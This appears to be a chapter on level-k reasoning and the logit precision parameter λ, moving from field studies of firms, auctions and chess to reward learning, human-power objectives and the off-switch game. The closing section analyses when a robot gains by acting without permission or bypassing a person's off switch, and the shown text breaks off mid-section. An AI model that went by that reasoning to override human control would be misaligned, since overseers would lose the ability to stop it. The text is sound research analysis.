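Everybody in the lottery knew roughly what a win was worth, but a company deciding where to open usually knows much more about its likely profits than a researcher does. When a 1996 law opened local telephone service in the United States to competition, many of the new companies crowded into the same cities and lost money. Goldfarb and Xiao (2010), in *Who thinks about the competition?*, studied 5,906 decisions by 96 firms about whether to enter particular mid-sized cities.

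In the model, a level-0 firm enters any city that would be profitable without competitors. A level-1 firm expects all the others to do this, so it tends to stay out. Higher-level firms expect a mix of lower-level competitors, and their tendency to enter falls between those of level-0 and level-1 firms.

Goldfarb and Xiao had no profit figures for individual cities. They assumed that expected profit depends on a city's population, income and business activity, on the number of competitors, and on random terms, one of which only the firm can see. They fixed the spread of this private term at one, which sets the scale of payoffs and leaves no λ to estimate. They attributed unexplained choices to private knowledge, where an experimenter would have counted them as imprecision, because a firm that enters an unpromising city may know something the researcher doesn't.

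A low rate of entry could mean that competition hurts profits a lot or that firms are good at anticipating it. The researchers used disagreement between firms to separate these explanations. Firms at levels 0 and 1 make opposite choices, while those at higher levels behave more alike, so a low τ is suggested when similar firms split sharply over whether to enter the same city.

The average τ in 1998 was 2.59, and it ranged from 2.36 to 2.90 under other versions of the model. Firms with experienced managers had a higher τ. Five years of experience was associated with a 26% higher τ than one year, and among managers with little experience, a degree in economics or business was associated with a 40% higher τ.

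These results assume that a manager's background affects entry only through better guesses about competitors. Some evidence supports this, since a manager's education and experience did not predict whether a firm survived after entry, controlling for the number of competitors. But Goldfarb and Xiao concede that experienced managers may instead have had better inside information about other firms' plans. Details also changed between drafts. In a 2008 version, Goldfarb and Xiao found no link between τ and the quality of a manager's university, while the 2010 version reports that τ was about 7% higher for graduates of the most selective universities.

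By 2002, the average τ had risen to 4.35, but this does not show that firms had learned. Only 42% of the 1998 firms were still operating independently, and those with a higher estimated τ had been more likely to survive. If half of the original firms had a τ of 1.2 and the other half 4.0, the average would be 2.6. If only the second half survived, the average would rise to 4.0 even though no firm had changed. At least half of the 83 firms in the 2002 data were new to the sample. By then, firms could also see where their competitors already operated, so they no longer had to guess which cities would be crowded.

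This kind of selection can make an estimate misleading when it is applied to a different group. An AI system that negotiates with long-established companies is dealing with firms that have survived, so a τ estimated from students or new firms could be much too low for them.

### Electricity auctions in Texas

Economists who study prices usually infer costs from them by assuming that firms play a Nash equilibrium. Without that assumption, a high price could come from an expensive power plant or a poor strategy, and more price data would not distinguish the two. Hortaçsu, Luco and colleagues (2019), in *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?*, avoided this problem by calculating costs directly from fuel prices and each plant's efficiency. They studied 12 firms in 99 auctions from August 2002 to January 2003, in which each firm stated how much extra electricity it would supply at each price.

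In the model, a level-0 firm meets its existing contracts and offers nothing more at any price. A level-1 firm expects its rivals to do the same, so it thinks it faces little competition and asks for high prices. Firms at higher levels expect more competition and offer more power at lower prices.

Hortaçsu and colleagues let a firm's τ depend on its size. They found that the smallest firm had about a 50% chance of being at level 0 and a 35% chance of being at level 1, while only the largest firms bid roughly as equilibrium theory predicts. Firms whose trading staff had a degree in economics, business or finance also had higher estimated levels.

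The researchers judge that the small firms could have earned enough from bidding well to pay for a trading operation. They estimate that, depending on the firm, bidding well would have brought in between $4.3 million and $37.4 million a year more than staying out of the market. Lack of information is not a good explanation for the firms' poor bidding, because the grid operator published combined bids two days later. Every firm except the largest would have earned more by always choosing the best reply to the bids from three days earlier.

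The researchers also visited some of the firms. The large ones had trading floors and several employees with PhDs, while staff at the small ones knew mostly about running plants and had little time for the auction. These anecdotal impressions suggest that a firm's level reflects how much time and expertise it has put into this market. This resembles Alaoui and Penta's account, in which people weigh the effort of reasoning against its benefit. A small firm that hired a good trader could rise several levels in a month.

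The model's level-0 assumption has better support than most. The researchers chose it partly because they had already seen in the data that the least successful firms bid this way. But they also considered alternatives. They rejected a version in which level-0 firms offer power at cost, because it predicts that bids are never priced above the best reply, and many real bids were. They rejected QRE because it predicts that firms choose profitable bids more often than unprofitable ones, while the small firms kept making unprofitable bids.

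A two-month shutdown at a nuclear plant provided a stronger test. With less power available, each firm faced weaker competition, so a strategic firm should have raised its prices faster as it supplied more. The three largest firms did this, while the three smallest responded only to changes in their own costs. Hortaçsu and colleagues also estimated the model without the shutdown data and used it to predict profits during the shutdown. Its predictions accounted for 56% of the variation in profits, compared with 25% for a model in which every firm responds optimally to its rivals.

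Firms barely improved during the six months of the study, even though the market had already been open for a year. *Understanding Strategic Bidding in Restructured Electricity Markets*, an earlier study, reports in its abstract that smaller firms moved closer to the theoretical benchmark over time. Selection was also slow, with only one of the 12 firms sold by 2005. Unlike telephone companies that entered the wrong cities, a power company could bid badly for years and survive, because auctions of this type handled only 2–5% of the electricity traded.

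### Films and rock-paper-scissors

Film studios sometimes release a film without showing it to critics first. A moviegoer who thinks about the studio's reasons should suspect that the film is bad. If all moviegoers reasoned this way, studios would gain little by withholding films from critics, except the worst ones. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012), in *To Review or Not to Review?*, studied 1,303 widely released films and found that withholding a film from critics was associated with 20–30% higher domestic box-office revenue. Their estimates of how far moviegoers think ahead were similar to those from laboratory experiments.

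This comparison depends on controlling for other influences on ticket sales. Studios decide which films to withhold from critics, and they may pick films whose fans never read reviews. The model would then misclassify the fans' loyalty as a failure to reason about the studio's decision.

Payoffs seem much simpler in rock-paper-scissors. *Behavior in Strategic Settings* (Batzilis, Jaffe and colleagues, 2019) analysed a million games on Facebook in which players could see information about their opponent's past choices. In the Nash equilibrium this information is useless, because everybody chooses at random. Many players used it anyway, especially when they stood to gain a larger advantage from it. Experienced players used it better and won more often.

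Even here, the researchers had to work out what players wanted. Both level-k and a version of QRE fitted better under the assumption that players tried to maximise their chance of winning and treated a tie as a loss. A researcher who counted a tie as half a win would get a different λ from the same choices. The effect of experience is also uncertain, because people who win may be more likely to keep playing.

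### Chess as a measure of precision

Chess programs, known as engines, play far better than any person and can assign a value to every legal move, so researchers can use them as an outside estimate of how good each decision was. Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, used these values to estimate precision from large sets of tournament games. Their model resembles the logit rule but has two parameters. Sensitivity is how strongly a player responds to small differences between moves, and consistency is how well the player avoids large mistakes.

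The estimates changed smoothly with players' Elo ratings, the standard measure of strength, which depends only on game results. Players with a given rating also made moves of about the same quality in different periods. This is some of the best evidence that precision can be stable, though it concerns groups of similar players in one activity they had practised for years.

The engine's values still differ from the player's payoffs, because the engine measures an advantage in pawns and the player wants to win the game. Under one common rule of thumb, a mistake that loses half a pawn in an even position lowers a player's expected score by about 7 percentage points. The same mistake by a player who is five pawns ahead lowers it by less than 2 points. If a researcher measured λ per pawn, a player who cares only about the result would therefore look about a quarter as precise in the second position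 as in the first.

Precision also depends heavily on the position. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) used millions of games to study positions that computers have solved completely. The difficulty of the position predicted mistakes much better than the player's rating or the time available. Zhu and colleagues similarly found that λ changes with the complexity of a game. A rating is therefore a better guide to someone's average play over a tournament than to their next move.

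The effect of time is harder to measure, because players decide how long to think. Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2022), in *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions*, found that professionals' faster moves tended to be better. But players move quickly when the right move is easy to see and slow down when they are unsure, so comparing fast and slow moves partly compares easy and hard positions, and the result doesn't show that hurrying helps. An AI system that used a person's response time to adjust λ could also confuse the effect of speed with the difficulty of the decision.

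### Whether laboratory values carry over

For people new to a setting, field estimates of τ look similar to laboratory ones. The first-week value of 1.8 in the Swedish lottery and the 2.6 for new telephone companies both fall within the range of 0 to 4.9 that Camerer and colleagues found in guessing games. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the range is wide and the two field studies define level 0 differently.

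The default τ of 1.5 is less useful for experienced players. The last estimates from the lottery and the telephone market were three to four times as high. But a designer can't simply raise τ with experience, because the Texas firms hardly changed.

There is much less evidence about λ. The lottery and chess studies estimate precision, but nobody could convert their estimates into a λ per dollar for a shopper or the user of a household assistant. These studies provide no good evidence that a λ measured in a laboratory holds outside it. A designer with field data would do better to estimate λ from those data and then check the predictions against a period when conditions changed, as Hortaçsu and colleagues did with the nuclear shutdown.

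## Effects of wrong rationality settings on AI that learns from people

Chatbot developers rely heavily on comparisons, in which a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A reward model, a neural network that scores answers, learns to match many thousands of these picks. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. Researchers call this process reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

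The reward model converts scores into predicted picks with the logit rule, but developers commonly leave out λ. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that this amounts to assuming that λ is 1. Recent work still does this. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), for example, does so for simplicity. A system built this way treats an expert and a tired beginner as equally reliable, and all questions as equally easy to judge.

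### Constant and varying errors

Assuming the wrong λ does little harm if the error is the same everywhere. If λ is 2 for everybody and every question, a reward model that assumes it is 1 will learn gaps between answers that are all twice their true size but in the right proportions.

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate study systems that learn from people making a series of decisions. They prove that, with unlimited data, a system that assumes the wrong value for the constant λ will still rank every possible way of behaving in the right order. They also show that any other error in the logit model can make this ranking wrong.

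An error that varies with the question is one of the harmful ones. Suppose annotators, the people who compare answers, have a λ of 2 in an easy domain, where the better answer is worth 1 more than the other. In a hard domain their λ is 0.5 and the better answer is worth 2 more. The logit rule then gives these results:

| Domain | True λ | True gap | Annotators who pick the better answer | Gap learned with λ = 1 |
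|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2 | 1 | 88% | 2 |
| Hard | 0.5 | 2 | 73% | 1 |

The reward model learns that the difference in the easy domain matters twice as much as the one in the hard domain, when the opposite is true. More data would not correct this, because the percentages are already exact.

Within each domain, the reward model still scores the better answer higher, so the error matters only when the system has to weigh a difference in one domain against a difference in the other. Suppose the easy comparisons were about layout and the hard ones about accuracy, and the chatbot has to choose between an accurate answer with a poor layout and an inaccurate one with a good layout. The true value of the accurate answer is 1 higher, but the reward model scores it 1 lower.

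In this example, the order reverses whenever λ is more than twice as large in the easy domain as in the hard one. Differences of that size are realistic, since λ varied by a factor of about three between two learning tasks studied by Eckstein and colleagues.

### A separate λ for each kind of feedback

One remedy is to measure λ separately for each type of feedback, because people may find it easy to say which of two routes is better but hard to steer a robot along the best one. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested this in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* with comparisons, demonstrations and decisions about when to stop a robot.

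They began with a calibration task in which the rewards were known. For each of four randomly chosen sets of rewards, a simulated person gave five pieces of feedback, and the researchers found the λ that best explained the feedback. The system then used this λ to infer an unknown set of rewards from five more pieces of feedback. When the simulated people made many mistakes, the estimated λ worked much better than a λ of 1, and about as well as the true λ.

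Overestimating λ did more damage than underestimating it. Suppose a person mistakenly picks an option worth 1 less than the alternative. Under the true rewards, the logit rule gives that mistake a probability of 27% at λ = 1 but less than 2% at λ = 4. A system that assumes λ = 4 will therefore treat a single mistake as strong evidence against the true rewards. Setting λ too low mostly just slows learning.

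Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend erring on the low side when a good estimate isn't available. This makes the system less overconfident, but it can't correct the ordering in the two-domain example. Assuming a λ of 0.5 in both domains would give gaps of 4 and 2, still in the wrong order.

A low guess can also lead a system to ask for the wrong kind of feedback. In one simulation, simulated people were very precise in comparisons (λ = 10) and very noisy in demonstrations (λ = 0.1). A system that assumed λ = 1 for all feedback underrated the comparisons. Using the right λ mattered a great deal for choosing which kind of feedback to ask for.

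The researchers also tried the method with seven real users, who each gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five sets of rewards. Slippery controls made the demonstrations hard. The researchers estimated λ from four sets and tested it on the fifth. The estimates improved what the system learned from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, where people were almost perfect. They helped most when the system could choose between the two types of feedback.

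These users did the calibration and the test in the same kind of grid with the same controls. Given the repeated tests described earlier, a λ measured weeks before or in a different task may be less reliable. The gap between two kinds of feedback may last longer than any one person's λ, because awkward controls affect everyone, but this is a guess, since the experiment did not include a later test.

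Calibration can fail even within one task. When Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who overestimate their chances of a good outcome, the best-fitting λ changed considerably from one set of rewards to another, and measuring it brought no benefit. Calibration is also hard for everyday preferences, because an experimenter can tell someone that red squares are worth five points but can't easily tell them how much to like a poem. Kaufmann and colleagues consider this kind of calibration infeasible for most tasks.

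### The wrong kind of irrationality

Measuring λ accurately is of limited use if people's mistakes aren't random. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with systematic biases, such as shortsightedness, excessive optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. The simulated people moved around 20 small random environments, and a system tried to work out from their behaviour which of 64 possible sets of rewards they had.

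When the system assumed logit noise instead of the actual bias, it often did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour. In a grid world, for example, a shortsighted person walks to a small reward nearby because they don't look far enough ahead to see a larger one. A system using the logit rule infers that the nearby reward is almost as valuable as the distant one, and further observations of the person strengthen that mistaken inference.

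The logit model in this comparison had a fixed λ of 10, so some of the damage may have come from overconfidence. In Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, using a measured λ reduced the harm from shortsightedness, but the system still learned less than one that modeled the bias.

Chan and colleagues also found that a bias can help a system learn people's preferences if the system models the bias correctly. In a driving simulation with four possible sets of preferences, drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same whichever set they had, so their driving revealed almost nothing about what they preferred. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. Their behaviour removed about half of the system's uncertainty about their preferences.

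In many cases, the system did much better when it assumed the right kind of bias with the wrong strength than when it assumed logit noise. This is encouraging, because the strength of a bias might drift from month to month as λ does. However, each simulated person had one bias that never changed. Georganas and colleagues concluded that real people have several rules of thumb and use different ones in different games. A system could therefore assume the right kind of bias for one task and the wrong kind for the next.

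### Worst cases and typical cases

No model of human behaviour will be exactly right, so it matters how quickly small errors grow. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved one discouraging result about this and one encouraging one.

The discouraging result applies when people choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any assumed model and any set of recorded actions, a person could behave almost exactly as the model predicts and the system could still get their preferences badly wrong. The proof constructs this person by changing their behaviour only at the recorded actions, and real people are unlikely to differ from the model in that way.

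The encouraging result puts a limit on the average error:

average squared error in the rewards ≤ (2 / c) × average difference between assumed and actual behaviour

Here the difference is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and c is a positive constant that depends on how behaviour responds to rewards. The limit holds only if, roughly, an option that has become less attractive as a reward rises does not become more attractive again as the reward rises further. Hong and colleagues expect this condition to be commonly met but give a simple navigation problem where it fails.

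The researchers tested the prediction with ten people who played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players, then gradually changed the system's model of the player from a near-perfect one to this imitation. As the model became more realistic, the system's estimate of where the player wanted to land steadily improved.

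This is a fairly easy test because every change moved the assumed player directly towards the real players, whereas a new theory of behaviour may fix one error and introduce another. The researchers also pooled the ten players' data, so the result doesn't show how well the system would have learned from any one of them.

Skalse and Abate (2024) are more pessimistic in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They studied errors in the assumed discount rate, which describes how much less a person values later rewards. However small the error, the system will learn rewards almost unrelated to the true ones for some preferences. The same is true of small errors about how the person's actions affect the world.

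Skalse and Abate also object to how Hong and colleagues measure error, because the size of a change in reward values doesn't show how much the preferences change. Doubling every reward changes the values a lot but leaves the preferences the same, and reversing the signs of very small rewards reverses the preferences with little change in the values. Skalse and Abate instead compare how two sets of rewards rank possible ways of behaving. A wrong but constant λ only rescales the inferred rewards, so it causes no error by this measure, but Hong and colleagues' measure would count the rescaling as an error.

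The two papers mostly answer different questions. Skalse and Abate want a guarantee that holds for every possible set of preferences, and acknowledge that ruling some out in advance could remove the worst cases. Hong and colleagues describe what happens on average under favourable conditions. Neither result shows that it is safe to use one λ when people's λ varies between situations, as the human studies suggest it does.

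### How far a person reasons about the learner

A system can also misjudge a person's level of reasoning. Someone who knows that a robot is watching may act as a teacher. Suppose the robot is learning whether it may walk on the grass. If both the grass and the pavement are allowed, a person who is just going somewhere is equally likely to take either, but a person who wants to teach the robot will always take the grass to show that it is allowed.

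If the person takes the pavement, a robot that assumes the person is teaching will conclude that the grass is forbidden. A robot that assumes the person is just walking, and starts with even odds that the grass is forbidden, will raise that probability to two in three. If the person was just walking, the first robot is more certain than the evidence justifies.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, distinguish literal people, who simply pursue the goal, from pedagogic people, who teach the robot. A literal robot expects the first kind of behaviour and a pedagogic robot expects the second. The paper proves that a literal robot with a pedagogic person always does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal person. A literal robot is by definition the best match for a literal person, so a pedagogic robot can do no better with that person. If the person starts teaching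 the literal robot, the result can only improve.

They then used data from 60 people who had crossed a grid with tiles of three colours, each of which was either safe or lost points. Some people earned points only for their own route, while others also earned the points scored by a learner who would study it. As the proof predicted, pedagogic robots with literal people did significantly worse than literal robots with pedagogic people. Surprisingly, the literal robot did slightly better than the pedagogic one even with people who were trying to teach, though not significantly.

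Differences between people explain part of this. Only 70% of those who had a reason to teach fitted the pedagogic model better than the literal one. In a simulation where people followed the pedagogic model 70% of the time, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. At 90%, the pedagogic robot should still have been more accurate than the literal one, so real people must also have departed from the model in other ways.

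Giving a robot a model that predicts people's behavior better may not help it infer what they want. Suppose people want either A or B, twice as many want B, and a third of each group behave ambiguously. A robot that knows this third but wrongly thinks A and B are equally common will judge an ambiguous person equally likely to want either. A second robot makes the same mistake about how common they are, but also wrongly believes that two-thirds of the people who want B behave ambiguously. It will correctly put the chance of B at two in three, because its two mistakes cancel.

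The literal assumption fits the evidence from games, where most people's level of reasoning changed from one game to another. A robot that assumes everyone is teaching it depends on a level that even one person may not maintain. But Milli and Dragan's proof only shows which mistake does less harm, and a robot that makes the literal assumption learns less from people who are teaching it.

### A separate λ for each annotator or question

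Researchers working on chatbots have recently tried letting λ vary. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes giving each annotator their own λ as a common approach, but criticises it for keeping each annotator's λ the same in every context.

If annotators have the same preferences and judge the same answers, a system can compare their λ values without a calibration task. Someone who picks the better answer 88% of the time has twice the λ of someone who picks it 73% of the time. Only the overall scale of λ remains unknown, which is harmless.

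Annotators do not all want the same thing. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a project in which two annotators agreed about 73% of the time. If all the disagreement came from mistakes and every question was equally hard, each annotator would have picked the better answer about 84% of the time. But the same agreement rate could arise if nobody made mistakes and 16% of the annotators had the opposite preference to everyone else. In that case, a system that assumed shared preferences would treat the minority's preferences as mistakes.

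*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) allows λ to be negative, so that the system reverses the choices of an annotator who consistently disagrees with the rest. This is a sensible defence against sabotage, but it would also reverse the preferences of a sincere minority.

A more cautious approach is to adjust each annotator's estimate only partly. *PEBS* (2026) argues that a pooled reward model fits the average annotator but no actual annotator. Its method adjusts for each annotator but shrinks the adjustments to limit the effect of noisy data. Shrinking them makes sense for λ, because its estimates are only modestly reliable when people repeat learning tasks.

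Kaufmann and colleagues also describe systems that use λ to decide whom to ask. Low reliability is a bigger problem for these systems, because the annotator who looks more precise today may well be the less precise one next month. Developers could reduce this problem by measuring each annotator repeatedly during the work.

A system can predict λ from contextual information instead of measuring it for everyone, as in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025). The paper's algorithm alternates between updating its estimate of the rewards and its estimate of λ. It also calculates a margin of error for each reward, so that a chatbot can write several answers and choose the one whose estimated reward has the highest lower limit.

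This addresses the right problem, since λ seems to depend on the question. But λ = 1 and a gap of 1 fit the hard domain's comparisons just as well as the true values do. To find the true values, the algorithm therefore needs either other comparisons or the designer's assumptions about how λ and the rewards may vary. If those assumptions are wrong, the margins of error can be too narrow.

Features of the question look much more useful than personal characteristics for predicting λ. Zhu and colleagues could predict λ in new games from the payoffs. Age, sex, grades and subject of study explained little of the difference in noise between l'Haridon and Vieider's students.

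### Letting a language model set λ

In May 2026, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, proposed setting λ separately for every comparison. A language model reads the question and both answers, then estimates the probability D that the person's choice reflects a cognitive bias. The system calculates

λ = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

where θ is the value of D at which λ falls to one half, and k controls how suddenly it falls. A choice that looks sound gets a λ near 1, and one that looks biased gets a λ near 0, so the reward model almost ignores it.

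The researchers tested this on questions designed to trigger biases, such as judging a detailed story to be more likely than a less detailed version of the same story. They paired a correct answer with a biased one and simulated the annotators' choices between them. In the main test, three out of four choices favoured the biased answer. They then trained a chatbot on the resulting rewards and counted how many of 2,900 new questions it answered correctly.

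| Biased choices for each correct one | Correct answers with λ = 1 | Correct answers with varying λ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Before this training, the chatbot gave the correct answer 42.4% of the time. Fixed λ values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 did no better than λ = 1 in the main test, and neither did random values. Under the logit rule, a positive λ implies that people choose the better answer more than half the time, so no positive λ could have described these annotators. Changing the fixed λ only changes how strongly the reward model favours the biased answer.

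In this method, λ therefore mainly measures how much the system relies on each choice, rather than how precise the person is. With three biased choices for every correct one, the reward model learns to favour the correct answer only if the language model gives biased choices less than a third of the λ it gives correct ones. This depends on judging each choice individually, so the method doesn't require a person to have a stable λ, which is an advantage over giving each annotator a fixed value.

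A majority can choose wrongly, as happened when Enke and colleagues gave students in Nairobi the rare-disease problem. But such puzzles have a correct answer, and there may be none for the language model to find when someone prefers a cautious investment or a blunt reply. Horter and colleagues also simulated choices rather than collecting them from annotators, and they acknowledge that letting a language model overrule what people say they want risks being paternalistic.

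The language model must also recognise irrational choices. If it mistakes a biased choice for a sound one, it overestimates the person's rationality and sets λ too high. Horter and colleagues used a small model for most of their tests. After they used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct cases where it systematically picked the wrong answer, it identified the more biased answer 82% of the time. On a smaller set of questions, the much stronger GPT-5.2 Thinking was right 98% of the time.

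The small model's mistakes were concentrated in particular biases. Varying λ instead of fixing it raised the chatbot's accuracy by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the small model recognised more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four that it recognised less than 55% of the time. A developer would therefore need to check the language model on each bias separately, which is difficult when only the user knows what they like.

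## AI objectives that contain the human's precision

In reward learning, a wrong λ distorts the system's estimate of what people want. Some researchers propose rewarding the system for what people are able to do, instead of having it infer what they want. That requires a model of how well people use their options, so λ becomes part of the objective, and an error in λ changes what the system optimizes for.

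### Rewarding an AI system for people's power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, define power as the ability to attain a wide range of possible goals. A goal is a set of states of the world that someone might want, such as being in a particular room. Their AI system estimates how well a person could attain each goal on a list of possible goals, then combines the results. It forms no beliefs about which goal the person actually has.

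Their revision, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), derives the formulas from explicit axioms. A person's attainment of a goal, C, is 1 if the goal already holds. Otherwise it is the average C of the possible next states, multiplied by a patience factor just below 1, so goals that take longer count for less. A person's power is then

power = log₂ (sum over all goals of C^ζ)

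Power is measured in bits, so someone who can bring about any one of eight outcomes with certainty has 3 bits. The exponent ζ, which must be above 1, sets how heavily reliability is weighted. With ζ = 2, a choice between two certain outcomes gives 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses makes four outcomes possible, each achievable with 50% probability, but gives only log₂(4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits. Power can be negative when chance decides most of what happens. Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2 partly because it makes the measure symmetric, with full control over k outcomes giving log₂ k bits and no control over k equally likely outcomes giving −log₂ k bits.

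When the robot adds up power across people, it gives the most weight to those with the least. At the 2025 settings, taking away one person's last choice between two options outweighs any gain to another person who already has at least one bit of power. λ therefore affects who gets help, because a system that overestimates a group's precision will also overestimate its members' power.

To calculate C, the robot has to predict what a person with a given goal would do. The 2025 paper treats people as part habit and part logit choice:

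P(action) = ν × P(action by habit) + (1 − ν) × P(action by the logit rule)

Here ν is the share of habitual behaviour, and the payoff in the logit rule is the person's own estimate of how well an action serves the goal. People also have fixed beliefs about what others will do, which reflect social norms and may be wrong. This is more realistic than QRE's assumption that beliefs are correct.

The model also makes a deliberately unrealistic assumption that people expect the robot to take the worst action it has not ruled out, which gives the robot a reason to make clear commitments. Heitzig and Potham designed the model mainly to give the robot good incentives, but λ can't be chosen for that purpose because the robot uses it to judge how much choice people can handle.

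The objective was tested in a small simulated grid where a locked door stood between a person and their goal. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, without knowing where the person wanted to go. The person was also simulated, so the test provides no evidence about how the objective works with a λ measured in real people.

### How many options to offer

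Suppose the robot can offer a menu of any length, and each option attains a different goal. The option the person wants has a payoff of 1 and the others have a payoff of 0. If there are k options, the logit rule gives the chance of picking the right one as

p = e^λ / (e^λ + k − 1)

All k goals are equally attainable, so power is log₂(k × p^ζ). A longer menu raises k but lowers p. Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives e^λ + k − 1 = ζk, so the best menu size is

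k ≈ (e^λ − 1) / (ζ − 1)

λ is in the exponent, so small errors have large effects. The table shows what happens with ζ = 2 if the person's true λ is 2.

| λ the robot assumes | Options it offers | Power it expects (bits) | Person picks the right option | Actual power (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.10 | 88% | 0.63 |
| 2 | 6 | 1.09 | 60% | 1.09 |
| 3 | 19 | 2.40 | 29% | 0.69 |
| 4 | 54 | 3.80 | 12% | −0.31 |

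A single option gives 0 bits, so by the robot's measure the person with 54 options would be better off with no choice. Doubling λ loses 1.40 bits and halving it loses 0.46, which seems to support the advice from reward learning to underestimate λ rather than overestimate it. But if the robot assumes a λ below about 0.88, it will prefer one option to two and make the decision itself.

Leaving λ out would be worse. An older measure of "empowerment", based on how much information a person's actions carry about what happens next, doesn't account for the person's mistakes. Heitzig and Potham point out that a robot maximising it would offer the person as many options as possible.

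The robot would also struggle to discover its error. The person with 54 options chooses the wrong one 88% of the time, but a robot with no beliefs about people's goals can't tell which choices were wrong. Heitzig and Potham suggest that λ might be estimated from observations, and cite a study that classified mental workload from recordings of brain activity. Workload may well affect λ, but someone would still have to measure the effect in tasks where people's goals are known.

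The formula also treats a menu as a flat list. Suppose the robot arranges the 54 options under nine headings of six. A person with a λ of 2 has a 60% chance of picking the right option under the right heading, so the right heading is worth 0.6 to them and the others are worth nothing. By the logit rule, they choose the right heading 29% of the time. Ignoring the slight delay, the same 54 options now give 0.71 bits instead of −0.31. A designer who isn't sure of λ may gain more from organising the menu than from shortening it.

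### What λ is measured in

In the menu formula, λ is measured per unit of goal attainment, while most laboratory estimates are per unit of money. To convert between them, a designer has to decide how much money attaining a goal is worth. With Wright and Leyton-Brown's estimate of 0.20 for each cent, a goal worth ten cents gives a λ of 2, and the robot should offer six options. If the goal is worth a dollar, λ is 20 and the robot should offer about 485 million options.

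Measuring payoffs as probabilities can also lead a robot that relies on the logit rule to conclude that people can hardly pursue long shots at all. Suppose a patient badly wants to recover, and one treatment gives a 5% chance of recovery while the other gives none. With a λ of 2, the rule predicts that the patient will choose the useful treatment only 52% of the time, because the payoffs differ by just 0.05. The 2025 model could correct this by allowing λ to depend on the goal, but the designer would then need a λ for every goal.

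### How often to ask for confirmation

Some decisions depend much less on precision. In another of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a person wants the robot to do either A or B and gives the wrong order with probability ε. The robot obeys only after the person has given the same order k times in a row, and starts again if the answers differ. Each answer takes one time step. In the 2026 version, attainment is

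C = γ^k (1 − ε)^k / [1 − γ^k × (1 − (1 − ε)^k − ε^k)]

where γ is patience. The numerator covers getting it right the first time, and the denominator accounts for repeated attempts.

The next table uses γ = 0.99 and ζ = 2. For comparison with menus, it converts each error rate into the λ that would produce it in a choice between two options one unit apart.

| Error rate | Equivalent λ | Best number of orders | Power at the best number (bits) | Power with two orders (bits) | Best menu size |
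|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.6 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 98 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 2 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 8 |
| 30% | 0.85 | 3 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 1 |

As the error rate rises from 1% to 30%, the best number of orders goes from one to three, while the best menu shrinks from 98 options to one. A designer who knew nothing about λ could have the robot ask for one confirmation every time and lose at most 0.14 bits in these three cases. (For people who answer almost at random, the best number falls again, because they rarely manage to confirm a correct order.)

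How the robot values time matters about as much as the error rate. The 2025 version did not discount the first round of questions and recommended three orders instead of two at an error rate of 10%. Both versions assume that each answer is an independent attempt. But many people click "yes" on a confirmation box without reading it, in which case a second answer repeats the first mistake and only adds delay.

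### The off-switch game

λ can also determine whether a robot accepts human control. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, consider a robot that tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person can either allow the action or switch the robot off.

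Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth +2 or −1 to the person, and the person knows which. Switching off is worth 0. Acting at once yields 0.5 on average. A perfectly rational person would allow only the good action, so deferring to them yields 1. A person who follows the logit rule sometimes stops a good action or allows a bad one, and deferring then yields

1 / (1 + e^(−2λ)) − 0.5 / (1 + e^λ)

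This is 0.25 at λ = 0 and 0.75 at λ = 1. It passes 0.5 at λ ≈ 0.42, so the robot does better by acting without permission when λ is below 0.42.

The threshold rises as the robot becomes more confident.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | λ needed for deferring to be better | Chance that such a person stops a bad action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.42 | 60% |
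| 90% | 1.70 | 1.52 | 82% |
| 99% | 1.97 | 2.68 | 94% |

An assistant that has watched someone for years, and believes it knows their preferences, will therefore defer only to a very precise person. If it is completely certain of those preferences, it will defer only to a perfectly rational person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible.

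They also derive a general formula for a robot whose beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve:

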